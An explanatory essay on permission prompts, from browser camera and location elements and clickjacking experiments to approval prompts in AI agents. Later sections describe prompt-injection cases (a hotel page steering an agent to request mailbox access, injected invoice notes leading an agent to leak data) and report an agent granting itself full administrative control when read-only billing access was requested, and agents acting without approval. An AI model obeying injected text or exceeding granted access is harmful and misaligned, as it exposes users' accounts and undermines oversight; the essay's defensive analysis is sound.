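The original element could request any of several permissions. Google trialled it from Chrome 126 to Chrome 143, then replaced it with a separate element for each purpose. Apple and Mozilla had argued that a single element would be too complex because each feature behaves differently, according to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). The first replacement was the location element, released in Chrome 144 in January 2026. It requests permission and also passes the location to the site, so a person who has already agreed can click it again to update their position without another prompt.

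The camera and microphone element took longer. *Intent to Ship*, a discussion on Chromestatus (2026), records that Google planned to release it in Chrome 149 but paused the launch in May 2026 and extended the trial to deal with feedback. Bruaroey had asked whether sites could use it to get permission before they needed to turn on the camera. He wrote that much of the earlier agreement between browser makers had depended on abandoning that idea. In *Media Capture Capability Elements (part of PEPC)*, a member of W3C TAG, the W3C's technical review group, also complained that Google had acted as if the group had approved the design when it had not. The element reached Chrome 151 that summer. Chrome Platform Status' *Capability elements* describes two more, one for the camera alone and one for the microphone.

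Vogelheim expects the original element to disappear in favour of these. The draft comes from a W3C community group and is not a W3C standard. Google's announcements record how the makers of the two other main browser engines, Mozilla for Firefox and Apple's WebKit project for Safari, responded to each version:

| Element | Date of Google's record | Mozilla | WebKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original permission element | June 2025 | Negative | Opposed |
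| Location element | November 2025 | Positive | No position |
| Camera and microphone element | April 2026 | Under consideration | No position |

The first row comes from *Intent to Extend Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2025) and the second from *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025). A reviewer pointed out that Mozilla's entry in the last row referred to a discussion of an earlier design, and Google then asked both organisations for new positions.

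Mozilla explained why it changed its mind in *2nd Request for Mozilla Position on an Emerging Web Specification*. It liked having a button that people would use every time, such as one that turns the camera on and off during a call and asks for permission only when necessary. Sites would no longer have to check whether they had permission and show different controls in each case. Mozilla therefore approved largely because the change would make permissions simpler for websites. Neither Firefox nor Safari supported the location element when it launched, according to web.dev's *New to the web platform in January*.

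### The argument over complexity

WebKit objected to the original proposal partly because the complexity of its rules on styling, timing and position suggested that the approach itself might be wrong. Marcos Cáceres of Apple raised more detailed objections, which the Google engineer andypaicu summarised. Cáceres argued that people won't recognise the button from one site to the next if sites can change it too much, but that developers won't use it if they can change it so little that it looks out of place. Browsers may also choose labels of different lengths, which could break a page's layout. Cáceres doubted that rules against dishonest sites would work for long, because developers would keep looking for ways around them.

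In 2025, after the element was split, Cáceres still found the restrictions on the location element seemingly arbitrary and difficult to implement, and predicted that the design would "fall apart because of the competing tensions" (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2025).

Google has responded to the point about styling by starting with strict rules and offering to relax them later. Penelope McLachlan of Google argued in 2023 that some control over the button's appearance was unavoidable, because the browser had to be confident that the person wanted such a disruptive dialog before showing it. Google also says that most of the complexity is there to prevent unwanted dialogs. The second dialog, which protects the camera, is simple to build.

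This is a good answer as long as the second dialog remains, because a site that gets around the styling or visibility rules can annoy people with a dialog but still needs them to click "Allow". At the 2024 meeting, however, participants discussed skipping the dialog for low-risk permissions, or when the person had granted access before. A single click on the button would then be enough, and the complicated rules that Cáceres distrusts would be the main protection against a stray click.

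## What experiments found about stray and knowing clicks

Huang and colleagues set out to measure accidental grants, which Google's trials of the camera button did not count. In February 2012 they ran simulated clickjacking attacks on paid participants, with and without defences, and recorded who clicked.

The researchers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each task took about a minute and paid 25 cents. The researchers hosted the task on a domain with no visible link to their institutions so that people would behave as they would on an unfamiliar site. They assigned each person at random to one of 27 groups. Most groups faced an attack, some with a defence and some without, and a few served as comparisons. The buttons were harmless copies of real ones, and the researchers explained the attack to everyone afterwards.

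They then removed 370 people who had taken part before and 1,087 whose task involved Facebook's "Like" button but who did not appear to be logged in to Facebook. That left 2,064 people.

### Double-clicks

The researchers tested the double-click attack described earlier, in which the second click lands on a Google account-access window.

| Defence | People who granted access |
|---|---|
| None | 43 of 90 |
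| Activation delay of 250 ms | 2 of 91 |
| Activation delay of 500 ms | 1 of 89 |
| Pointer re-entry | 0 of 88 |

Many of the people who escaped the undefended attack were lucky. For 31 of them, the window took more than half a second to open, and by then they had probably finished double-clicking.

In a 1984 experiment with computer mice, the most common gap between the two clicks of a double-click was 250 milliseconds. By default, Windows treats clicks up to 500 milliseconds apart as a double-click. These figures give some support to the half-second delay in today's browsers, at least as protection against double-clicks. Mozilla's original two-second delay never had such support.

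The groups were too small to rank the three defences. If pointer re-entry failed for 2% of people, a group of 88 would show no failures about one time in six. Huang and colleagues preferred pointer re-entry because a page can get around a fixed delay by persuading someone to wait before clicking.

### The fake cursor

The fake-cursor attack on the webcam dialog succeeded against 31 of 72 people. In a control group that saw the same advertisement with a working "skip this ad" link and a normal cursor, 4 of 68 still pressed "Allow". The researchers had expected a few people to do so out of curiosity.

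The attack might have tricked more people with a more irritating advertisement. Only about half of the control group tried to skip the one used, and 26 people watched the full minute, perhaps because it came from a charity. If the same proportion of the attacked group wanted to skip, the fake cursor tricked about 84% of them.

An activation delay cannot correct a false cursor, so Huang and colleagues tried to draw people's eyes to the real pointer. When they stopped the page from hiding the real cursor, 12 of 72 people still fell for the attack. They also tried freezing everything outside the dialog, including the video and the fake cursor, as the real pointer approached. When the freeze began at the dialog's edge, 11 of 70 people pressed "Allow". When it began 20 pixels away, only 3 of 72 did, about the same rate as in the control group. Muting the sound or darkening the rest of the screen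 made no measurable difference, but so few people were still clicking that the experiment could hardly have detected one.

### A game that needed no trick

The third set of groups played a whack-a-mole game, clicking as fast as they could on buttons that popped up around the screen, with a $100 prize to keep them trying. Many of the buttons had labels such as "great" and "awesome", or a smiley face. The researchers wanted players to get used to ignoring what the buttons said.

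One group's next target was the "Allow" button in the webcam dialog. The page did not hide the button, place it under the pointer just before a click, or fake the cursor, but 69 of 71 people still clicked it. In a matching group whose target was the "Like" button, 83 of 84 did.

These were mostly knowing clicks. The players saw a button and meant to press it, even if few thought about what it would do. Only 13 of the 71 gave survey answers suggesting that they had not meant to click or would have objected to the result. An activation delay would barely have slowed them, since a player whose click has no effect can click again. Pointer re-entry would not have helped much either, because the game already made players move the pointer onto each new target.

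People do not press "Allow" on every pretext, however. Another 73 people saw the advertisement with no skip link and an instruction to press "Allow" to get past it, and only 6 did. The comparison is rough because this group could wait for the advertisement to end, while the players were trying to win a prize. The game also gave players a reason to stop reading buttons, and agents that ask for approval dozens of times a day create the same problem.

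### Two ways to count

Huang and colleagues tested their defences against a harder version of the game, which combined a fake cursor with a button that appeared just before the expected click. The groups in this test saw only the "Like" button, so the results below do not cover webcams.

The basic defence combined pointer re-entry, screen freezing and a 500-millisecond activation delay. The researchers assumed that an attacker would know about the delay, so their game put the button in place about half a second early. For some groups they added an entry delay, which starts each time the pointer enters the button instead of when the button appears.

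| Defence | Clicked on the pointer's first entry | Clicked at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 of 84 | 83 of 84 |
| Basic defence, no margin | 42 of 77 | 76 of 77 |
| Basic defence, 10-pixel margin | 27 of 78 | 67 of 78 |
| Basic defence, 20-pixel margin | 12 of 73 | 51 of 73 |
| 20-pixel margin and 250 ms entry delay | 6 of 77 | 46 of 77 |
| 20-pixel margin and 500 ms entry delay | 3 of 73 | 45 of 73 |
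| 20-pixel margin and 1,000 ms entry delay | 1 of 71 | 45 of 71 |

The last column counts everyone who clicked the button within ten seconds, while the middle column counts only those who clicked the first time their pointer entered it.

The researchers separated stray clicks from knowing ones after reading their logs. Many people had noticed the button, moved the mouse around it for several seconds and then pressed it. Some may have wanted to finish the game sooner, and others may not have minded "liking" the page. The defences were not meant to stop knowing clicks, so counting them as failures would have hidden how well the defences worked against stray ones.

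The last four rows are the most useful because the margin stays the same while the entry delay grows. Across these rows, first-entry clicks drop from 12 to 1, while the total hardly changes. With the longest entry delay, 45 of the 71 participants still clicked in the end. The extra wait removed nearly all the clicks that look stray and few of the others. For the last row, the researchers also had to raise the activation delay from 500 milliseconds to at least a second.

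The first-entry count also has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues chose it after seeing the data, and it treats anyone whose pointer entered the button twice as having thought about the click, although a hurried player could cross the button, come back and click without noticing the button.

The researchers had expected a survey to identify the same people, but it did not. When they removed everyone in the one-second group who reported a deliberate click or did not mind the result, 25 of the remaining 38 still counted as victims. Some of these people denied having clicked, although the logs showed them hovering for seconds before the click. The researchers trusted the logs, which seems right. The true number of stray clicks was probably higher than 1 but, judging by the logs, well below 45.

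The experiment also used the browsers of 2012, and Flash has since disappeared. The dialogs were copies, and the researchers simulated the pointer defences instead of building them into a browser. The participants were paid workers hoping for a prize, which gave them more reason than most people to click through whatever appeared, and 84% of those recruited were under 35. These limitations are unlikely to explain a drop from 43 of 90 to 2 of 91, but differences of a few people between groups of about 70 mean very little.

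### Real prompts and faster clicking

Hazhirpasand and colleagues used browsers' genuine webcam prompts in their basketball game. Their 120 participants were unpaid students at a private technical institute, who believed that the test measured how fast they could click. Each browser had 40 players:

| Browser | Activation delay | Players who pressed "Allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on Android | No | 38 of 40 |
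| Safari on a Mac | No | 29 of 40 |
| Chrome on a Mac | Yes | 19 of 40 |

The delay did far worse here than against double-clicks. A double-click ends with the second click, but these players clicked less than 70 milliseconds apart and could still be clicking when a short delay ended. The 19 players saw an older version of the prompt. Google later changed desktop Chrome so that a prompt that appears during rapid clicking accepts no input until the person has paused for a second.

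Safari and desktop Chrome also differ in where they put their prompts and how they shape the buttons, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the delay alone. Seven of the 11 Safari players who escaped did so only because their pointer had slipped off the target.

In interviews, nine of the 19 people caught in desktop Chrome realised that they had pressed "Allow" but did not know what the dialog was for. More time would have helped them see the dialog but not understand it. Only eight of the 120 participants knew how to take a permission back.

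### Visible and still unnoticed

Activation delays are based on the assumption that people will notice a button if it stays in view long enough. *Clickjacking Revisited* (Akhawe, He and colleagues, 2014) used five short games to test this assumption on 568 Mechanical Turk workers. In each game, a copy of the "Like" button stayed fully visible for at least a second before the click, twice as long as most browser prompts wait.

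They describe a click as the end of three steps: a person pays attention to something, works out what it is and then acts. A timer ensures only that the thing was on the screen. Each game interfered with a different part of the process. In one, players watched one corner of the screen while clicking in another. In a second, they practised a sequence of movements until it became automatic and so hard to stop halfway.

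| What the game exploited | Caught, leaving out people who reported a knowing click | Caught, as a share of all players |
|---|---|---|
| A briefly misleading pointer | 99% | 57% |
| Weak vision away from the centre of gaze | 55% | 46% |
| A practised sequence of movements | 20% | 17% |
| Misjudging where a fast object is | 29% | 21% |
| A learned signal for when to click | 53% | 27% |

The middle column shows the rates Akhawe and colleagues published. They left out 180 people who said they had clicked knowingly, which makes the rates higher than they would be among all players. The last column adds those people back to the total without counting them as victims. Even these lower rates may be too high, because the researchers relied on the same survey questions that Huang and colleagues had found people answering inaccurately. They also had no control group to show how many people would have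 pressed the button without a trick.

Still, at least one player in six pressed a button by mistake after it had been in plain view for a second. A somewhat longer delay would not solve this, because the page can keep people looking elsewhere until the delay ends. The result applies less directly to browser-owned prompts, since a page cannot control where they appear. However, the basketball game shows that a page can be built around a prompt's usual position.

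Akhawe and colleagues also doubted most alternatives to the delay. They expected that a game could train players to ignore a darkened screen, or to move the pointer off the target and back as part of play. The only strong defence they saw was a second click in an unpredictable place. They did not test it, and they accepted that it would be more work for users.

### The double-click attack in 2024

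In December 2024 Paulos Yibelo, a security engineer at Amazon (Hurley, 2025), published a new version of the double-click attack. A page asks the visitor to double-click, perhaps to prove that they are human, and the second click lands on a real button on another site, such as one that gives an outside application access to the visitor's account. Yibelo demonstrated account takeovers at Salesforce, Slack and Shopify.

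The basic idea behind DoubleClickjacking goes back to Ruderman's 2002 report, and Huang and colleagues tested a version in 2012, although Infosecurity Magazine's *New DoubleClickjacking Attack Bypasses Protections* describes the attack as novel. Yibelo reports that his version works however fast or slowly the person double-clicks, and that it affects almost every website. His demonstrations support the claim that many sites were exposed, but they don't show how many people would fall for the attack, because he did not test it on a group of people.

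Like the 2012 attack, Yibelo's uses an ordinary window, so rules against framing do not stop it. The browser's activation delay does not help either, because it protects only the browser's own prompts. A page asking for access to a Slack account belongs to Slack, so Slack has to protect it.

Yibelo proposes keeping the important buttons on such pages inactive until the visitor moves the mouse or presses the Tab key. He says Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub do something similar. Like pointer re-entry, this requires an action that is not part of the second click of a double-click, but it is less strict because any mouse movement counts. He says users notice no difference, but gives no measurements. Most of the sites he contacted chose to fix the problem but some did not, so he wants browsers to offer a standard protection.

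*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) found that a malicious Android app could use animations to get people to tap on permission dialogs without realising it. All 20 people in the study failed to notice at least one version of the attack. Google and Mozilla have fixed the vulnerability in their browsers, according to TU Wien, where some of the researchers work.

### Clicks in everyday use

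None of these experiments can show how often stray clicks happen outside a laboratory. In 2012 Huang and colleagues knew of no real attack that relied on timing. Beer and colleagues searched 99,705 Android apps for signs of their own technique and found none.

The best evidence on ordinary prompts comes from a Google study, *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024), which analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. People allowed between 67% and 70% of the camera requests they saw, depending on whether they had just clicked or typed on the page.

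Harbach also questioned 1,102 people about five seconds after they had allowed a site to use their camera. About 80% gave at least one reason that he classed as rational, such as wanting to use a feature or trusting the site. Another 4% of answers included wanting the prompt to go away, and 5% included not remembering what they had done, compared with 24% among people who had refused the camera. A stray click could explain why someone didn't remember the decision, but so could ordinary inattention.

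Fewer than one in 25 of the people invited after allowing the camera answered any questions, so these percentages are only approximate. They suggest that in everyday use, most people who allow a camera mean to. If so, an activation delay would not change their decision.

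## How agents ask for access, and where the browser delay carries over

People who let a website use their camera have usually just clicked something on the page, so they expect the prompt. An agent may need permission ten minutes into a task, when the user is reading something else or typing the next instruction. The prompt can then open just before a click or keystroke meant for something else, even if no attacker arranged the timing.

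### From request to action

Suppose the mail assistant works through a web browser and has written a reply for its user. Its next step is to press "Send".

The model first proposes the click. With OpenAI's developer tool for this, the proposal is a short piece of structured text giving the action and its position on the screen, such as a left click at 405, 157. It is marked "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing it. Nothing happens in the mailbox until the harness performs the click. Google's *Computer use*, a similar tool for Gemini models, also supplies the model's reason for each action.

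The harness then checks the proposal against its rules. Google's tool can attach a decision from an internal safety system on whether the action is allowed, blocked or needs confirmation. OpenAI leaves the decision to the developer's software, and warns developers not to treat the model's request, or instructions on the screen, as the user's permission. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default has no network access and usually confines the agent to the current project folder. A separate policy determines when Codex must ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

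If the rules require approval, the harness pauses before the click and shows a prompt. When the model requests several actions at once, OpenAI tells developers to have the harness stop before the first one that needs approval. Scripts are harder to check because a model can write one that performs dozens of actions, and a single prompt at the start would cover them all. OpenAI therefore wants the checks built into the functions the script uses.

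The person may not be there to answer. A browser leaves an ignored camera request pending, but an agent that waits all night gets nothing done. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how a user found in July 2026 that Claude Code was choosing for itself when nobody answered one of its multiple-choice questions within 60 seconds. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, apologised and said it should have been optional, which it now is. Thariq had not designed these questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one. In November Anthropic (2026) added a more cautious setting for permission requests. With this setting, Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise wait for approval, then continues with the task.

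An approval may cover one action or many. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser extension that lets Claude operate websites. On some sites, the extension offers "Allow this action" and "Always allow actions on this site". The "always allow" option is much broader than a browser's permanent camera permission, which covers one feature. Even then, Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, but the guide doesn't list sending a message among these exceptions.

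If the user approves, the harness presses "Send", takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model, which proposes the next action. OpenAI tells developers that if the user refuses, they should inform the model which actions ran and which did not before it continues.

### What current products ask about

Claude in Chrome has three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. An older version of the side panel instead asks the person to approve a plan at the start and then interrupts less often. "Automatically approve" relies mostly on a safety check by Claude, and "Skip all approvals" removes the check and the pauses. Anthropic requires explicit permission for certain actions in every mode, but does not explain how this fits with skipping all approvals.

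Google's equivalent is Gemini in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes confirmations that work alongside a separate model, which reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI's guidance is for developers building their own agents, so the last column below shows recommendations that a particular product may not follow.

| Action | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome | OpenAI's guidance |
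|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Prohibited | Ask, or have the person do it | Ask each time |
| Sending a message | Depends on the mode | Ask, or have the person do it | Ask each time |
| Signing in | Ask before entering potentially sensitive information | Ask before using a saved password | The original request can be enough |
| Deleting data | Prohibited if permanent | No specific rule given | Ask each time |
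| Accepting a browser's permission prompt | Ask before granting an authorisation | No specific rule given | The original request can be enough |
| Opening a banking or medical site | Ask for every action on certain unnamed sites | Ask first | No specific rule given |

Some confirmations in Gemini in Chrome are more dependable than others. Chrome compares each address with a fixed list of sensitive sites, and the model has no direct access to saved passwords. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that it may not always do so.

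The products also differ in when they ask. Someone who has just given Claude a task is probably watching for the plan and expecting to approve it. OpenAI tells developers not to ask early, and to let the agent do as much safe work as possible before it pauses at the risky step. This lets the person see the exact message or payment instead of approving vague future steps, but they can't predict when the prompt will appear.

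### Accidental answers

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was typing a message while the agent worked. Just as they were about to press Enter, the agent asked to check out files, which can replace the current versions with stored ones. The keystroke approved the request and the user lost work, according to *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*. The user, whose version of Cursor dated from August 2025, said that Cursor had fixed this bug once before.

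Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor had a similar problem. SynapseAI's *VS Code*, an entry in a database of agent faults, summarises a report that the approval prompt took the keyboard focus while someone was typing, so pressing Enter, the space bar, "1" or "2" could approve the request. To prevent accidental approvals, the entry recommends a script that answers prompts before they appear. The script approves almost every request, because it allows all file edits, and any shell command that does not contain one of two dangerous phrases.

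Mouse clicks can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic added mouse support to Claude Code's permission prompts when it runs in full-screen mode in a terminal, a text-only window for typing commands. Some people replying to Thariq complained that Claude Code registered a click as an answer when they had clicked on the terminal only to bring it to the front. One said the click was nowhere near the question. Anthropic later added a setting that turns mouse clicks off. Firefox avoids part of this problem by ignoring clicks on prompts in inactive windows.

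Stray input can also refuse a request. Eugen reported in *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command* that pressing Command and Enter to send a message in Cursor cancelled a command waiting for approval. In another Cursor report, *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, focus moved to the editor when the agent paused for approval, so the rest of the user's sentence ended up in their code. Google's Antigravity editor erased a half-typed message when an approval prompt appeared, according to a user's report titled *UI Bug*.

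These are individual complaints and give no idea how often such accidents happen. A rough calculation helps. Suppose someone sends 20 messages an hour while an agent works, and the agent opens 40 prompts an hour at unrelated moments. Each prompt takes the keyboard focus and accepts Enter as "Yes", and the person needs 300 milliseconds to notice it. The expected number of accidental approvals per hour is then:

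20 × 40 × 0.3 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.07

That is about one accident every 15 hours of work, not counting stray letters or mouse clicks. A product with many thousands of users would produce such accidents every day, though any one user might put theirs down to bad luck.

### An Enter key 120 milliseconds too late

Suppose the mail assistant's user has typed "looks good, thanks" and is about to press Enter to send it. The assistant opens a prompt asking to delete 200 emails. The prompt takes the keyboard focus, with "Yes" already selected. The user presses Enter 120 milliseconds later, too soon to have reacted to the prompt, and approves the deletion.

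| Design | Effect of pressing Enter | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" selected, no delay | Approves the deletion | |
| "Yes" selected, 500 ms delay | Does nothing | A second Enter may approve |
| No button selected | Does nothing | A shortcut key may approve |
| Focus stays in the message box | Sends the message | A mouse click may still land on the prompt |

A 500-millisecond activation delay stops the accident because the harness ignores the keystroke, which arrives only 120 milliseconds after the prompt appears. If the harness also restarts the timer after early input, as Firefox does, "Yes" becomes active at 620 milliseconds.

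But the delay is less reliable here than against a double-click, because the person wanted Enter to send their message. The message is still in the box, so they may press Enter again at 900 milliseconds, when the prompt is active. By then they have had time to notice the prompt, but they may still be looking at the message. Akhawe and colleagues found that people pressed a button by mistake even after it had been in plain view for a second.

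If no button is selected, neither press of Enter approves anything, however long the person takes to notice the prompt. This works only if other common keys don't answer the prompt either. Numbered menus are convenient in a terminal, but if "1" means "Yes", someone typing a date can approve a request by accident. However, in *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests*, a Cursor user reported it as a bug that Enter did not approve a request. If "No" were selected by default, a stray Enter would not harm the mailbox, but the agent might abandon a step that the user wanted.

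Keeping the focus in the message box is the best remedy for this example because it is the only one that lets the person send the message. The Cursor user who lost files proposed nearly the same rule, that nothing else in the chat window should take the focus while there is text in the chat box. The prompt can appear beside the conversation, where the person has to click it or use a separate shortcut to answer. It also needs an activation delay in case it opens under the mouse pointer, and it should appear away from the "Send" button.

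This is harder in a terminal, where the prompt often replaces the line the person was typing on. OpenAI's sample code for developers has a simple alternative. Before running a script the model has written, it requires the person to type "yes" and press Enter. The program treats an empty answer from a stray Enter as a refusal, and does the same with "looks good, thanks". OpenAI describes asking before every script as a conservative demonstration. Typing a word forty times a day would be tedious, but this method might suit rarer requests, such as permanently deleting files.

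### Agents that ignore early keys

Some agent developers have added their own version of the browser delay. According to *Friday patch*, Charm's release notes for its programming agent Crush, the permission dialog now ignores keys for up to 350 milliseconds after it appears, to stop people from answering by mistake while typing.

The code in Klukas's *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens (#3055)* makes the dialog wait for a pause in typing. The dialog ignores every key until 200 milliseconds pass without a keypress, or until it has been open for 1.5 seconds. The upper limit prevents a held-down key from blocking the dialog indefinitely, much like the ten-second limit in Firefox. The wait also applies to Escape and to choosing "Deny" by keyboard, but not to mouse input.

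This rule protects fast typists better than slow ones. At 40 words a minute, with five keystrokes to a word, keystrokes are about 300 milliseconds apart, which is longer than the pause that ends the wait. The dialog would ignore at most one keystroke from someone typing steadily at this speed before it began accepting them. In Crush, "a" allows the request, "s" allows it for the rest of the session and "d" denies it. The next "a", "s" or "d" in the person's sentence would answer the prompt, like the final "y" in Ruderman's typed-word attack. Requiring a 500-millisecond pause would protect this typist until the 1.5-second limit, and removing the single-letter answers would help everyone.

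Factory's programming agent, Droid, had a slightly different fault. According to Releasebot's *AI Coding Assistants Release Notes*, Factory stopped its approval prompts from accepting a key that the person had pressed before the prompt appeared. This can happen when a program stores keystrokes and reads them later. Discarding stored keystrokes when the prompt opens solves this, but the prompt still needs a delay or a safer layout to guard against a key pressed 120 milliseconds later.

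An approval prompt also has to show the whole request. Browser makers worry about a page covering part of a prompt, but in a terminal, a long shell command can run off the bottom of a small window. Since October 2026, Claude Code has not let people approve an action from its list of recently blocked ones if they cannot read it in full, even when the only problem is that the window is too short.

### Consent pages for agent connections

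When someone connects an agent to an online account, the click that grants access often happens on a web page that the agent's developer does not control. For example, the harness opens the mail provider's page, which names the application and lists the access it requests. If the person clicks "Allow", the provider issues a token, a secret string that lets the application use the mailbox without the person's password. The token may work for months unless someone revokes it.

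Huang and colleagues used a page of this kind in their double-click experiment, and the same attack works against people who use agents. An attacker could register an application called "Mail Assistant" and make a visitor's second click land on "Allow". The attacker's application then receives the token, so the approval prompts in the victim's own agent offer no protection.

This attack works even if the provider stops other sites from framing its consent page, so the provider also needs a defence against badly timed clicks, such as an activation delay or the mouse-movement check that Yibelo proposed. The harness can't add these defences to the provider's page.

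An agent that operates a browser may also reach a consent page during a task. Anthropic requires explicit permission before Claude in Chrome grants an authorisation, and OpenAI recommends asking each time before an agent changes persistent access such as API keys, which work much like tokens. The person must then approve the harness's prompt before the agent can give consent on the provider's page. A stray keystroke on the harness's prompt could let the agent grant access that lasts long after the task, so that prompt should have at least as much protection as a request to send one email.

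If someone accidentally connects a legitimate agent to a mailbox, they may still be able to block its actions. The provider now accepts the agent's token, but the harness can ask for approval before the agent deletes anything or sends a message. Telling the harness to stop using the mailbox does not necessarily cancel the token, so the person may have to revoke it with the provider.

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools and data. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) reports that the November 2025 version of MCP requires the program running the agent to get the user's explicit consent before using any tool. The specification also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this rule. As of February 2026, MCP had no standard message for requesting approval and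 no field for marking a tool as requiring it.

A service can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the specification warns developers not to rely on these labels for security. A malicious operator could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A harness that skips the prompt for every tool labelled read-only would then run it without asking, so the prompt's delay and button layout could not protect the user.

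Each developer therefore has to decide when to show a prompt and how to protect it from stray input. A few browser makers can fix a camera prompt for most web users, but Charm's change to Crush doesn't protect Cursor users. Users can also remove the protection themselves. Ou reports that some have inserted their own code into Claude's desktop application to bypass its confirmations.

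## When the agent is deceived or mistaken and the person is not

Even if an approval prompt ignored every stray click and keystroke, a person could still read it, deliberately press "Yes" and give the agent access it should never have requested. The mistake would have happened before the prompt appeared, when the agent decided what to ask for.

In clickjacking, a page deceives a person about what their click will do, as the basketball game did. An agent can make a different mistake, because it has to work out what access the user's task needs. A page may mislead it, or it may misjudge the task. The prompt then accurately describes a bad request, and the person has a reason to accept it because they want the task finished.

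Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* says these prompts are meant to ensure that access matches what people intend and expect. Someone joining a video call can judge this easily because they know whether they want to be on camera. The judgment is harder when an agent requests access during a task it was given, because the person has to compare the request with work they probably did not watch.

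### Who is deceived, and who clicks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may understand the user's goal but go further than the user would approve, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. It may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, such as treating a shared system as a test copy. A prompt injection may redirect it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice at the time of writing.

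For the design of a prompt, it matters more who has been deceived and who presses the button:

| Case | Who is deceived | Who clicks | What half a second changes | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page times a camera prompt to catch a click | The person | The person, by accident | It blocks a double-click, but not always repeated clicking | An activation delay or pointer re-entry |
| A page misleads an agent, which then asks for access | The agent | The person, knowingly | Nothing | A check by software that has not read the page, and limits on which sites the agent can use |
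| An agent misjudges the task | Nobody | The person, knowingly | Nothing | A comparison of the requested access with the user's own instructions |
| An agent misdescribes its request | The person | The person, knowingly | Almost nothing, because the true details may not be on the screen | A prompt built from the action itself |

The cases can overlap. An agent that has followed an injected instruction may go on to describe its request in misleading terms.

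Designers of permission systems for agents mostly plan for a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 such systems. Most of those that specified a threat model were designed to handle prompt injection or the model's own errors. All but one were designed on the assumption that the agent and its provider were benign.

### A hotel page that leads to the mailbox

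Suppose someone asks an agent in their browser to compare prices at three hotels. One hotel's page contains a line, addressed to AI assistants, claiming that the member price depends on a code in the visitor's email. The agent treats this as part of the job and requests access to the person's mailbox. The harness shows a prompt, "Allow the assistant to read your email?", and the person thinks about it for 20 seconds. They remember joining a loyalty scheme once, decide the request makes sense and press "Allow".

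All three of Huang and colleagues' guarantees hold, and the activation delay ended more than 19 seconds before the click. The person may be mistaken about why the agent requested access to the mailbox, but if so, the mistake came from the agent, which got it from the hotel's page.

Without an agent, the hotel's page could not have reached the mailbox. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops one site from reading or changing another site's content. An agent that can use both sites can carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They showed that, with ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, a page could use the agent to take content from another site embedded in it, and an embedded frame, such as an advertisement, could take content from the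 page around it.

Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet had enough access for the same attack, but the researchers, who did not try to develop a sophisticated injection, found none that worked on them. When the researchers told each agent to do what a page instructed, ChatGPT's agent mode complied and the other three refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a misled agent can reach than of how easily a page can mislead one.

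A confirmation delay offers no protection when an agent acts without showing a prompt, as some do. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial products in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting. But its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, opened Gmail without asking, and they found no way to set permissions for it.

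An injection can also lead to a prompt with nothing suspicious in it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. To spot the problem, the user would need to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

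### Read-only billing access

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company that apparently involved no attacker. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role (a named set of permissions) that grants full administrative control of the account.

Read-only billing access lets someone look at costs and invoices. Full administrative control lets them change or delete almost anything in the account, and usually give other people access. Anthropic does not explain why Claude chose the administrator role. An administrator can normally see the bills too, so the role would probably have met the user's request while granting much more access than they asked for.

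Claude Code was running in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. That model detected that the role granted far more access than requested. Anthropic reports that in this and two similar incidents, Claude either found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user.

Suppose the harness had shown the user a prompt instead. The user remembers asking for billing access and sees a command that assigns a role. Unless they recognise the role's name, the command looks like the next step in the job. Waiting half a second, or even a minute, does not tell them what the name means. A better prompt could put the two facts next to each other:

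- Your request: read-only access to billing
- This action grants: full control of the account

The person could then see the mismatch without knowing anything about the cloud provider's roles.

The reviewer in auto mode makes a similar comparison. It receives the user's messages and the commands that Claude is trying to run, but the harness removes Claude's explanations and the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The results may contain text from web pages and files, so removing them keeps most injected instructions away from the reviewer.

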